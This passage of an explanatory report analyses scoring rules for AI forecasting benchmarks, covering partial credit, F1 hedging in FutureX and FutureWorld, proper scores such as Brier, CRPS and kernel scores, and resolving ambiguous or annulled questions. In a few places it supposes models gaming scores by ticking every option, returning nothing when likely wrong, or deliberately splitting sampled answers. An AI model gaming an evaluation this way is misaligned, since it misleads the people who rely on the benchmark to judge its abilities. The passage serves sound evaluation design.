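| Cutoff: half credit counts as right | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Cutoff: only full credit counts as right | 0.16 | 0 |
| Credit for the party lowered to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1296 |
| Half credit also for a wrong name from the right party | 0.4225 | 0.2025 |
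| Party and person as separate claims, scores averaged | 0.485 | 0.405 |

A cutoff turns grades back into 0s and 1s, so the stated number is again a probability, the chance that the answer meets the cutoff. The forecaster then does best by giving the vaguest answer that meets it. If half credit is enough, the incentive to be vague is far stronger than without a cutoff. A cutoff set at the level of detail the question asks for works, but it treats a wrong name from the right party the same as a wrong name from the opposition. Cutoffs also magnify small disagreements between graders. At a stated 70%, a grade of 0.6 instead of 0.4 changes the score by 0.28 without a cutoff and by 1.4 with a cutoff at 0.5.

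Weighting credit by specificity gives the party answer less credit. A credit of 0.4 is low enough here, because it is below 44%. But a forecaster who gave the favourite only a 25% chance would still name the party, so no fixed weight works for everybody. One variant applies the weight to the whole score and grades the party claim as simply true or false. The forecaster can then honestly state 90%, but naming the favourite scores better only if the weight is below about 0.20.

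All-or-nothing scoring suits conjunctions such as "the favourite will take office before June", which counts as right only if both parts hold. The number is again a probability, here of the whole conjunction. But this scoring penalises detail. If the date has a 70% chance of being right, independent of the name, adding it cuts the expected score from 0.16 to about 0.08. A forecaster will therefore leave the date out unless the question requires one.

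The remaining option, nested claims, removes the conflict altogether. The question asks for a party and a person, each with a probability, and the grader scores each as right or wrong. Suppose the forecaster gives 90% for the party and 40% for the person. The average score is 0.815 if the named person wins, 0.415 if somebody else from the party wins, and −0.485 if the party loses power. The forecaster still gets partial credit, but nobody has to decide that naming the right party is worth one half. Leaving out the person lowers the expected score by 0.08. In general, a sincere extra claim can only add to the expected score, so a specific answer no longer does worse in expectation than a vague one.

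A simpler approximation keeps one answer and one number but gives half credit to a wrong name from the right party. Naming someone then never lowers the forecaster's score. But the best number to report is 65%, and a reader can't recover the 90% and the 40% from it.

Nested scoring requires the question to fix the levels. Otherwise, a forecaster could add a level such as "the next prime minister will be an adult, 100%" and collect a full point for it. Graders should also expect answers that look contradictory. If one party has a 55% chance spread over many candidates, and its rival has a 45% chance with a single candidate, the honest answer names the first party at the party level and the rival's candidate at the candidate level.

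### Half true or half sure

A grade of 0.5 can record either partial success or the grader's uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster predicted that the government would fall and the opposition leader would take over. If the government fell but somebody else took over, half the prediction came true. Now suppose the forecaster predicted only that the prime minister would leave office by June. The prime minister resigned in May but stayed on as caretaker, and the grader can't tell whether that counts as leaving office. The prediction is right or wrong under the correct reading of the question, and the 0.5 is the grader's probability that it is right.

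The formula 2*qg* − *q*² handles a grader's doubt well because it is linear in *g*. At a stated 80%, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. The average is 0.16, which is also the score at *g* = 0.5. So if the grader's doubts are well calibrated, scores are correct on average, and the forecaster still does best by reporting its probability of being right. The formula *g* − (*q* − *g*)² gives 0.41 at *g* = 0.5, so a forecaster could gain by writing answers that graders can't decide, which is a second reason to avoid that formula.

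The 0.5 for the prediction that came half true is its actual grade, not an average over possible verdicts. More evidence won't change it, whereas a second grader or a ruling from the official source could turn the caretaker case into a 0 or a 1. Rounding 0.5 down to 0 is a policy choice about what counts when a claim is half true, but when the grader is unsure, it gives the wrong grade half the time. Graders should therefore record how much of the claim came true and how sure they are as separate numbers.

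### What current benchmarks reward

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FutureX*, set up a live test that draws about 500 questions a week from 195 websites. It has four levels, which Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, describe as single-choice questions, questions with several right answers, and open-ended questions about slow-moving and then fast-moving quantities. The levels carry 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, used the benchmark's own scoring function on past questions and give its rules:

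- level 1 requires an exact match;
- level 2 uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct selections divided by the number of selections plus the number of right options;
- levels 3 and 4, where answers are ordered lists, give 1 for the right items in the right order, and otherwise 0.8 times the share of the true items that the answer contains.

None of these rules accepts a probability, so a forecaster can't gain by reporting its uncertainty honestly. The best it can do is choose the answer with the highest expected grade, which under F1 is often a hedge.

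*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to grade the multiple-choice questions in its daily benchmark. One example question, about a football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki, has three options: a home win, a draw or an away win. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. Ticking only the home win has an expected F1 of 0.40. Ticking the home win and one other option raises that to 0.7 × 2/3, or about 0.47. Ticking all three guarantees 0.50, even though only one of them can happen. When only one option can be right, adding a second tick raises the expected F1 if that option is more than half as likely as the favourite.

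The effect is large compared with real agents' scores. On questions with three or four options, some of which have several right answers, ticking every option guarantees at least 40 points out of 100 per question, and at least 50 if there are three options. Han and colleagues tested six frontier agents over four days, and the agents' averages on these questions ranged from 36.7 for Grok 4.20 to 47.4 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A program that ticked every option would certainly have beaten Grok, and would have beaten all six agents if every question had three options. On questions with 5 to 26 options, ticking everything guarantees only 7.4 points, but Grok (6.3) and GLM-5.1 (2.8) scored even lower. Formatting may explain some of this, since the instructions to agents state that writing out an option's text makes the answer wrong.

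Han and colleagues prevent hedging on yes/no questions by giving a score of 0 to any answer that ticks both options, which would otherwise earn a guaranteed 0.67. Zeng and colleagues add unrelated options to questions from prediction markets to make the questions harder to search. As a side effect, this lowers the score from ticking every option, but an agent that recognises the unrelated options can still tick all the plausible ones.

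The rule for lists encourages a similar hedge because the formula, as Chetlapalli and colleagues state it, has no penalty for extra items. Suppose a question asks which car will top a sales ranking, and three cars each have a 30% chance. Naming one car has an expected grade of 0.30, while listing all three has an expected grade of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, unless the question or the code limits the length of the list. Order also has little effect on the grade, since the right three cars in reverse order earn 0.8. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), where agents rank experiments by their results, instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which gives a reversed ranking −1 and a random one 0 on average. Some credit for membership is reasonable in FutureX because answers must also pick out which items belong on the list, but 0.8 is a lot.

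For numbers, FutureWorld's rule is

max(0, 1 − ((*v̂* − *v*) / 3σ)²),

where *v̂* is the forecast, *v* the true value and σ the standard deviation of the latest eight values, including the true one. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Suppose a forecaster thinks the price of hogs will be either 9 or 11 yuan per kilogram, with equal chances, and σ is 0.5. Answering 9 has an expected score of 0.50, and answering 10, a price the forecaster is sure will not occur, scores 0.56 either way. Including the true value in σ has an odd effect too: the tolerance grows with the surprise. If a price stands still for seven days and then jumps, a forecaster who predicted no change scores 1/9, however big the jump was.

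Han and colleagues use a proper scoring rule, the Brier score, when they train their agents on yes/no questions. The agents give a probability for each question in training, but the daily benchmark has no place to state one.

Asking for probabilities doesn't encourage forecasters to report their real beliefs if the score is linear in those probabilities. *FutureX-Pro* (2026) has agents forecast a product's sales on Temu, an online marketplace, as a list of values with probabilities. The score is the sum of each value's credit multiplied by its probability. For products with sales above 999, a value gets a credit of 1 if it falls in the true range and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes there is a 60% chance of one range and a 40% chance of another expects to score 0.52 by reporting those probabilities and 0.60 by putting everything on the first range. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the same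 rule, where the score equals the probability assigned to the true outcome, as its example of an improper score. Most models in *FutureX-Pro* scored higher with distributions than with single values. This shows only that the listed values, weighted by their probabilities, were closer to the truth than the single guesses, not that the models had "strong uncertainty calibration", as the paper concludes.

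*SocietyBench* (2026) has the same flaw, since it penalises the absolute distance between probability and outcome. It defends this choice by noting that the Brier and logarithmic rules rank the tested models in the same order. That is good evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't make the absolute-distance rule safe to train on.

Two other benchmarks do reward honest probabilities. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes a test that asks for a probability on every option and applies the Brier score to the whole list. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes 1,515 yes/no questions scored with the Brier rule and 392 numeric ones scored with a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier rule to quantities. Either approach would suit FutureWorld's longer questions, such as one that lists 22 terms Google might mention on an earnings call. An agent could give each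 term its own probability.

A scoring rule can also reward a model for not answering. Following the FutureX protocol, Chetlapalli and colleagues drop a question from a model's average if the model returned nothing readable, so a model could raise its average by returning nothing when it expects to be wrong. Only 40 of their 2,500 answers were unreadable. Their own method combines the votes of several models, and they count a tie as a miss because the group could otherwise raise its score by declining questions its members disagree about.

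Small advantages of this kind can change a system's place on the FutureX leaderboard. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that the leaderboard ranks systems over the latest eight weeks with a Bradley–Terry rating, which estimates strength from who beats whom. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reproduces the ranking of 17 August 2026, in which the leader averaged 53.59 points and the fourth-placed system 51.93. If those averages use the published weights, a system that gained eight points on level 2 by ticking more options would close nearly all of that 1.66-point gap without forecasting any better.

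## Scoring dates, numbers and near-miss answers

A forecaster who is wrong by a week has done better than one who is wrong by a year, and a grader may want the score to reflect that. But giving a single answer partial credit for closeness changes which answer an honest forecaster should give. This problem goes away if the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome and the rule scores the whole distribution, giving credit for probability placed near the truth. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

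### Ordered categories

Suppose a forecaster predicts in which of four successive periods a law will be passed, giving them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, which add up to 1. As before, the multi-category Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the options, and the logarithmic score is −log *p* for the option that happened.

With two options, this Brier score is twice the yes/no version, because it counts the same error once for "yes" and once for "no". Both rules are strictly proper, but neither accounts for the order of the periods. If the law passes in the first period, a forecaster who put 60% on the second period gets the same penalty as one who put 60% on the fourth.

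The ranked probability score compares running totals instead. Let *P*ₖ be the stated probability that the law passes by the end of period *k*, and let *O*ₖ be 1 if it has passed by then and 0 if not. The penalty is

(*P*₁ − *O*₁)² + (*P*₂ − *O*₂)² + (*P*₃ − *O*₃)².

The fourth term is always zero because both totals have reached 1. Each of the other terms is an ordinary Brier penalty for the yes/no question "will it pass by the end of period *k*?" The forecaster does best by answering each question honestly, so the sum is also strictly proper.

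The table scores three forecasts when the law passes in the first period.

| Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.02 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6) | 1.02 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.32 | 2.30 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the forecast's running totals are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, so the ranked penalty is 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.69. In the second row, they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the penalty is 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 = 1.49. Some software divides the ranked penalty by the number of terms, here three, and would report 0.23 and 0.50.

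The ranked score measures distance in categories rather than days, so it treats neighbouring periods as one step apart even if the first three last a month each and the fourth lasts a year. A question writer who wants the penalty to reflect calendar time can weight each term by the length of the period or drop the categories.

### Numbers and dates

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does for numbers what the ranked score does for categories. Let *F*(*x*) be the stated probability that the quantity will be at most *x*. If the true value is *y*, the penalty is

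∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. This is a Brier penalty for the question "will it be at most *x*?", added up over every threshold *x*. As Gneiting and Raftery point out, the result is in the same unit as the quantity, and for a forecast that puts everything on one value it is simply the absolute error.

A forecaster who thought hog prices of 9 and 11 yuan equally likely did better under FutureWorld's rule by answering 10. With the CRPS, the penalty for stating the 50/50 split is 0.5 yuan whichever price comes true, because the squared error in *F* is 0.25 across a gap of 2 yuan. The penalty for answering 10 is 1 yuan. Answering 9 gives a penalty of either 0 or 2 yuan, which also averages 1.

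Forecasts of dates also need a deadline, because the event may never happen. Without one, a forecast that put any probability on "never" would get an infinite penalty if the event did happen, because the grader would keep adding up the error over an endless range of later dates. With a deadline, the grader stops adding there, and the probability of "not before the deadline" becomes a lump at the end of the scale. The CRPS can handle such lumps, and Gneiting and Raftery give the example of rainfall forecasts, which have a lump of probability at exactly zero.

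Suppose the window is 100 days, and a forecaster gives 60% to day 30 and 40% to "not before the deadline". If the event happens on day 40, the penalty is 0.6² for each of the 10 days between day 30 and day 40, plus 0.4² for each of the remaining 60 days, which comes to 3.6 + 9.6 = 13.2 days. If the event doesn't happen within the window, the penalty is 0.6² for each of the 70 days after day 30, or 25.2 days.

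This treats an event on day 99 and one that never happens as nearly the same outcome, which may not suit the question. The grader can place "not before the deadline" later, say at day 150. That adds 50 times the Brier penalty for "will it happen by the deadline?" to the score, and the rule stays proper as long as the grader chooses that day before anyone forecasts.

The logarithmic score can use a probability density in place of a probability, but then a forecaster who knows that dates come in whole days and prices in whole cents can get an excellent score by putting very tall, narrow spikes of density on exactly those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting challenge in Southampton. The problem disappears if the forecaster gives probabilities to whole days or cents, or if the grader uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

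Penalties in real units are harder to average over questions, because an error of 1,000 votes outweighs an error of 1 yuan. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of how language models estimate real-world quantities, divides a model's average CRPS by that of a small-sample statistical baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparisons with a reference forecast are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible over many questions. Dividing each question's penalty by a number fixed in advance avoids the problem. A geometric mean over single questions would be much worse, because one exact hit by a forecaster claiming certainty would make the whole average zero.

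### Whether closeness should count

Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should reward closeness. Local rules don't, because they depend only on the probability given to what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the logarithmic score is the only differentiable proper local rule, apart from rescaled versions of it. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. They call his view "subject to debate" and think sensitivity to distance is particularly desirable when forecasts have several peaks.

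In the table, the forecast (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) gets a better ranked score than (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6). A defender of local rules would call this a mistake, because the first forecast gave half as much probability to what happened.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. In 2012 Constantinou and Fenton recommended the ranked score based on five invented matches. In the most contentious one, the home side wins. One forecast gave 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gave 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer the 57% forecast as "more indicative of a home win". It also gets the better ranked score, 0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better.

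Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, objects that one result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. Even if a home win had been certain, the ranked score would still have been better for the forecast that gave it less probability, because that forecast gave more to a draw, which could not have happened.

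Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each rule identifies a perfect forecaster. He turned bookmakers' odds on 39,343 matches into probability distributions, drew one of these to serve as the truth, and simulated a result from it. One forecaster always stated the true distribution and the other stated a similar but wrong one. When the second forecaster's errors were small, the logarithmic score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked score. With larger errors, the logarithmic score still tended to do best, while the Brier and ranked scores did not differ significantly from each other.

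This is weaker evidence against distance-sensitive rules than it looks. The logarithmic rule was likely to win a test in which one forecaster is perfect, because comparing two forecasters' logarithmic scores amounts to comparing the likelihoods of their distributions, which is the most powerful way to tell a true distribution from a false one. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so scoring them means weighing one kind of error against another, a case Wheatcroft leaves to future work. Someone betting on the exact result has good reason to use a local rule, but someone planning around a date usually loses less from an error of a week than from an error of a year, and a distance-sensitive rule reflects that.

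(Anyone programming the ranked score should not copy the formula printed in Wheatcroft's paper, which squares the errors before adding them up instead of after. On the four-period example it gives 2.65 and 1.95, which reverses the order. His discussion of the match above fits the correct formula.)

There is also a practical reason to score free-text answers by how close they are to the correct one. A logarithmic score would give an infinite penalty to a forecaster that never produced the exact answer in a handful of attempts, however close those attempts came.

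### Kernel scores

Numbers and ordered categories come with a natural distance. Kernel scores extend the same idea to any outcomes for which a grader can define one. If *y* is what happened, *Y* and *Y*′ are two independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, and *d* is the distance, the penalty is

E *d*(*Y*, *y*) − ½ E *d*(*Y*, *Y*′).

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) points out that a forecast collapsed to a single point would minimise this term, so by itself it is improper, like the absolute-distance rule for yes/no questions. The second term is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, which measures the forecast's spread. Subtracting it gives credit for expressing uncertainty.

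The factor of one half balances the two terms. If there are two possible outcomes and a forecaster believes the first has a 70% chance, it does best to state 70% when it gets credit for half the average distance. It would do best to state 100% with no credit for spread, and 60% with credit for the full average distance.

Several rules already described belong to this family. If *d* is the ordinary distance between two numbers, the kernel score is the CRPS. If *d* is the number of steps between ordered categories, it is the ranked score. If *d* is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, it is half the multi-category Brier score, as *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) notes. The straight-line distance between lists of numbers gives the energy score, which can grade a forecast of several quantities at once, such as every party's share of the vote. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective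 on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026), the logarithmic score is not in the family.

Categories with near misses often form a tree, with parties as branches and politicians as leaves. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) proves that counting the steps between two leaves gives a strictly proper kernel score. Two members of the same party are 2 steps apart, and members of different parties are 4 steps apart. Suppose a forecaster gives the ruling party's favourite 60%, her rival in the party 30% and the opposition leader 10%, and the favourite wins. The penalty is the average distance to the outcome, 1.0, minus a credit for the forecast's spread, 0.72, which leaves 0.28. If the forecaster had swapped the 30% and the 10%, the penalty would have been 0.44, but the Brier score would have been the same.

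On a tree, this penalty is the sum of the Brier penalties for every person and every party. It is therefore close to scoring the party and the person as separate claims, but it covers the whole distribution, not only the names the forecaster mentioned.

Hilfiker and colleagues also show that several popular distance measures for trees are improper. One of them, used for image classifiers, averages the distance to the model's top few guesses. Earlier researchers had improved a model's result on it by reordering the guesses, without retraining the model.

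### Grading sampled answers

A language model that answers in words rarely states a probability for every possible answer, but a grader can ask it the same question many times and treat the answers as draws from its distribution. The grader then estimates the penalty as the average distance from the answers to the outcome, minus half the average distance over all pairs of answers. Waghmare and Ziegel give this estimate and note that it is unbiased for independent draws.

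Suppose a model answers the question about Ukraine's prime minister ten times, saying "Svyrydenko" seven times, "Shmyhal" twice and somebody else once, and the grader uses the same-or-different distance. Of the 45 pairs of answers, 23 differ, so the model gets a credit for spread of ½ × 23/45, or about 0.26, even though it never stated a probability. If the answer turns out to be Svyrydenko, the average distance to the outcome is 0.3 and the penalty is about 0.04. If it turns out to be Shmyhal, the penalty is 0.8 − 0.26 = 0.54, whereas a model that had said "Svyrydenko" all ten times would get a penalty of 1.

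Two details of the calculation affect honesty:

- The average over pairs must leave out each answer's zero distance to itself. A grader who includes those zeros gives too little credit for spread. With two samples, a model that believes 70% would do best to give its favourite answer 90% of the time; with ten samples, 72%.
- The answers must be independent. A model that could see its earlier answers might give one "Svyrydenko" and one "Shmyhal" on purpose. With two samples the penalty would then be zero whichever of them won, the same as for a perfect forecast.

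If the forecaster instead lists answers with probabilities, the grader should apply the kernel formula directly. The two draws in that formula may be the same answer, so the average should include the resulting zero distances.

For numerical forecasts, *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) treats each of ten runs as one draw and computes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from them. All three language models tested did better than three time-series models, but only the language models could read background text. For text, *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduces BrierLM, which estimates a Brier score from a model's samples alone, so it works for models whose probabilities are unavailable.

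Sampling several answers takes time and computation. Scoring ten answers to a question requires 55 distances, ten to the outcome and 45 between pairs of answers, and a long-reasoning model may take minutes over each answer. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tries to avoid repeated sampling for numbers by training small probes to estimate the mean, median and quantiles from the model's internal representations. It finds that these representations carry information about the model's uncertainty. Sampled answers also depend on the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, so a score applies to the model at a particular temperature.

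### When the distance breaks the guarantee

A kernel score is proper only if the distance meets a condition that mathematicians call conditional negative definiteness. The distance must be symmetric, and for any answers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and any weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that add up to zero,

Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) ≤ 0.

When there are finitely many possible answers, the score is strictly proper if the sum is below zero for all weights except all zeros. In plainer terms, for any two forecasts, the average distance between a draw from one and a draw from the other must be at least as large as the mean of the two average distances between draws from the same forecast.

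A language model can rate the distance between two free-text answers, but nothing guarantees that its ratings will meet this condition. Suppose a question asks what a central bank will do, and a model grader rates the distance between "raise interest rates" and "cut interest rates" at 1 because they are opposites. It rates "change interest rates" at 0.2 from each because that answer overlaps with both. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sum is 0.4, which is above zero. A forecaster who thinks a rise and a cut equally likely has a lower expected penalty if it always answers "change interest rates" (0.20) than if it reports what it believes (0.25), which is the outcome the formula was designed to prevent.

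Those ratings also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, but checking for such violations isn't enough. For example, suppose three specific answers are each at distance 2 from the others, and two vague answers are at distance 2 from each other and 1 from every specific answer. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. Yet a forecaster who thinks the three specific answers are equally likely expects a lower penalty for splitting its probability between the two vague answers (0.50) than for reporting what it believes (0.67).

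Answer matching can fail in the same way. If a matcher labels A and B as equivalent, and B and C as equivalent, but A and C as different, the resulting distances break the condition. The distances meet the condition if the answers are first sorted into groups, with each answer in exactly one group.

The safest way to score closeness by degree is to give each answer a position and calculate distances from the positions. A grader could ask a model to place every answer on a few numerical scales, such as the size of a rate change and its date, and add up the differences. Or it could use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and take the straight-line distance between the lists. Both methods meet the condition, but neither guarantees that the distances are meaningful. An embedding may put "raise interest rates" close to "cut interest rates" because the phrases share most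 of their words. A forecast of the opposite outcome would then be scored as a near miss.

### What researchers have measured on text

Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, applied part of this method to language models to estimate uncertainty rather than to grade answers. They wanted to know whether the spread of a model's answers predicts when it will be wrong. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, also presents the work as a way to estimate uncertainty.

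They sampled answers from OPT models of several sizes to 7,983 factual questions from CoQA and 17,943 from TriviaQA. They embedded the answers and measured how similar each model's answers were to one another, which corresponds to the second term of the kernel score. In almost all cases, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than five established measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

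The text experiments did not use the first term, the distance to the truth. Instead, Gruber and Buettner counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold. Earlier work had found that this test agreed with human graders 89% of the time on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. So the experiments support measuring spread with embeddings, but they don't test whether a full kernel score ranks forecasters sensibly, and none of the questions involved forecasting.

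Their experiments on other media also give a reason not to use spread alone as a grade. They computed full kernel scores for generated images and speech, and spread correlated strongly with the score in both. But the correlation was negative for speech, where the model's output varied least on the examples it had learned worst.

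## Ambiguous, annulled and wrongly recorded outcomes

Every scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, but sometimes there is no clear or correct outcome to use. The question may be unclear, the facts may be unknown, the event may have happened only in part, or the resolver (the person or program that decides the outcome) may have recorded the wrong answer. A resolver in doubt can annul the question, record a fraction between 0 and 1, ask a panel or wait. Most of these remedies can change which forecast scores best.

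### Unclear questions

Metaculus resolves a question it cannot settle as "Ambiguous" if reality is unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and as "Annulled" if reality is clear but the question is not. Forecasters get no score in either case. Metaculus considers this fair because two people can read a question carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, and scoring it would punish one of them through no fault of their own.

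Its administrators also have milder remedies. They can clarify a question that is still open, preferably soon after it opens, when few forecasts depend on the old wording. If a source closes down, they try to replace it with an equivalent.

Polymarket puts disputed outcomes to a vote. According to Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone can dispute it within two hours. If traders dispute a second proposal too, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on the answer. Voters choose between "No", "Yes", "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early", according to Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*.

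Disputes are rare but disproportionately affect large markets. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets, 529,408 of which had records showing whether traders had disputed them. Traders had disputed 0.31% of the markets with records, but those disputed markets accounted for 8.6% of the group's trading volume. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source for the outcome as for contracts that settle from a mechanical data feed.

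A vote produces an answer without making the question clearer. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market worth over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The voters decided it was not, and critics objected that the decision was subjective and that too few people controlled it.

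In June 2026, a $345 million market stalled over whether an interim agreement announced by the US and Iran counted as the "permanent" end to hostilities that the contract required. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that nine token holders controlled half the voting power. Forecasters were therefore partly predicting how a few anonymous people would interpret the word "permanent".

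Metaculus also uses panels, but names their members in the question. It reserves these "Resolution Councils" for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site.

### Unknown facts

If the facts may still come out, the simplest course is to wait. In March 2026 Polymarket held back payment on a market worth more than $115 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders were still arguing over the timeline of the attack. Under its rulebook, Kalshi, a US prediction market, can postpone a contract's expiry until the data arrive. If the outcome still can't be determined, the exchange decides on a fair split between the two sides.

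An AI test can more easily wait to resolve a question, since nobody's money is tied up. But any ranking published in the meantime leaves the question out, which temporarily has the same effect as annulling it.

When the outcome is unknown, a resolver can also record a probability. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on Manifold, where users create and resolve their own markets, discusses what to do when a creator who promised to judge the outcome has disappeared. One commenter argues that "we don't know" is different from "not applicable", and would settle the market at a fair estimate of the chance that the creator would have said yes.

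The choice of fallback value affects which forecast is best to give. Suppose there is a chance *u* that the facts never come out, and the resolver then records the value *r*. A forecaster who believes "yes" has probability *p* if the facts do come out does best to state (1 − *u*)*p* + *ur*. With *p* = 90%, *u* = 10% and a fixed fallback of 50%, the best forecast is 86%.

### Events that partly happened

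*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* also recommends fractions for events that partly happened. If a creator decides that an event "counts as 75% YES", they can settle the market at 75%. A forecaster's stated number then becomes an expected grade, as it does with partial credit. Fractions are uncommon on Polymarket, where 0.4% of the markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro studied ended in a 50–50 split, a void or some other indecisive settlement.

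If an event counts as partly true, as a fraction *r*, a grader can apply the Brier rule in two ways. The first compares the stated probability *q* with *r*, for a penalty of (*q* − *r*)². The second averages the penalties for "yes" and "no", weighted by *r* and 1 − *r*, which adds *r*(1 − *r*) to the first penalty. The added term doesn't depend on the forecast, so both methods rank forecasters identically on any one question. But if an event counts as 50% true, a forecaster who said 50% gets a penalty of 0 under the first method and 0.25 under the second. When forecasters can choose which questions to answer, the first method therefore rewards them for choosing questions likely to end in a fraction.

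The market's own price is a third source of fractions, as in Kalshi's market on Khamenei's departure. Under the terms quoted by InGame, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay out at the last price before his death. Kalshi's chief executive said the rule was meant to prevent people from profiting from death. According to WYSU (2026), traders were furious and felt duped, although the rule was in the terms.

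Copying this rule would be a mistake in a forecasting test, because if the fallback is the crowd's probability, a forecaster gains by moving towards the crowd even when it has good reason to disagree.

### When annulment favours one forecaster

Annulling questions is neutral overall only if those questions would have turned out like the rest, even though nobody gains or loses points on them.

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether two countries will sign a permanent peace deal within a year. In 30 cases they sign one, in 50 they sign nothing, and in 20 they sign an interim agreement, which a strict reader would count as a "no". Forecaster A says 30% every time, and forecaster B says 40%. The table gives their average Brier penalties, where lower is better.

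| Treatment of the 20 interim agreements | Share of "yes" | Forecaster A (30%) | Forecaster B (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "no" | 30% | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Annul | 37.5% | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Count as "yes" | 50% | 0.290 | 0.260 |

Under the strict reading, A is perfectly calibrated and wins. Annulling the borderline cases removes 20 outcomes that would all have been "no", and B wins. If the resolver had annulled 20 questions at random, A would still be expected to win, with a score of 0.210 to B's 0.220.

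If a question might be annulled, a forecaster generally scores best by reporting the probability of "yes" *given that the resolver doesn't annul the question*, rather than the overall probability of "yes". In the extreme case, a question can only resolve "yes" or be annulled, perhaps because nobody could ever prove a "no". The forecaster then scores best by stating 100%, even if it thinks the event has a 5% chance. Metaculus treats such an imbalance as a reason to annul the question.

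Annulment does no harm if the question itself asks for a conditional probability, because everyone knows in advance that the forecast is conditional. Metaculus has pairs of questions such as "if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "if it doesn't rain today, will it rain tomorrow?", and annuls the one whose condition didn't come true.

For other questions, the resolver should decide whether to annul before seeing any forecasts, then recompute the ranking with the borderline questions counted each way. If the ranking changes, as it does in the table, the test doesn't show which forecaster is better. Dropping questions because the test's search tool can't answer them can also change the ranking, since an event that didn't happen usually leaves fewer reports than one that did.

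### How often an automated resolver is wrong

A wrong resolution should be corrected. Metaculus re-resolves questions if it finds a mistake, although it requires stronger evidence for complaints that nobody raised while the question was open. Manifold can overrule resolutions that break its guidelines. The owner of a test can also correct an outcome and recompute the scores, but this does not undo what a model learned from training on the wrong outcome.

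Language models now resolve many questions, so their error rates matter. In January 2026, Bosse and colleagues at the company FutureSearch ran a system that gave each of its 1,499 questions to three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, one of which had a different prompt. The agents disagreed on 131 questions, and for those a fourth agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the answer.

The system annulled far too few questions. The expert who checked 100 questions by hand thought three should be annulled, and the system had annulled one of those. It annulled five questions in the whole set, or 0.3%. If the expert's 3% rate held for the whole set, about 45 should have been annulled. All five annulments came from Claude, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed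 the source.

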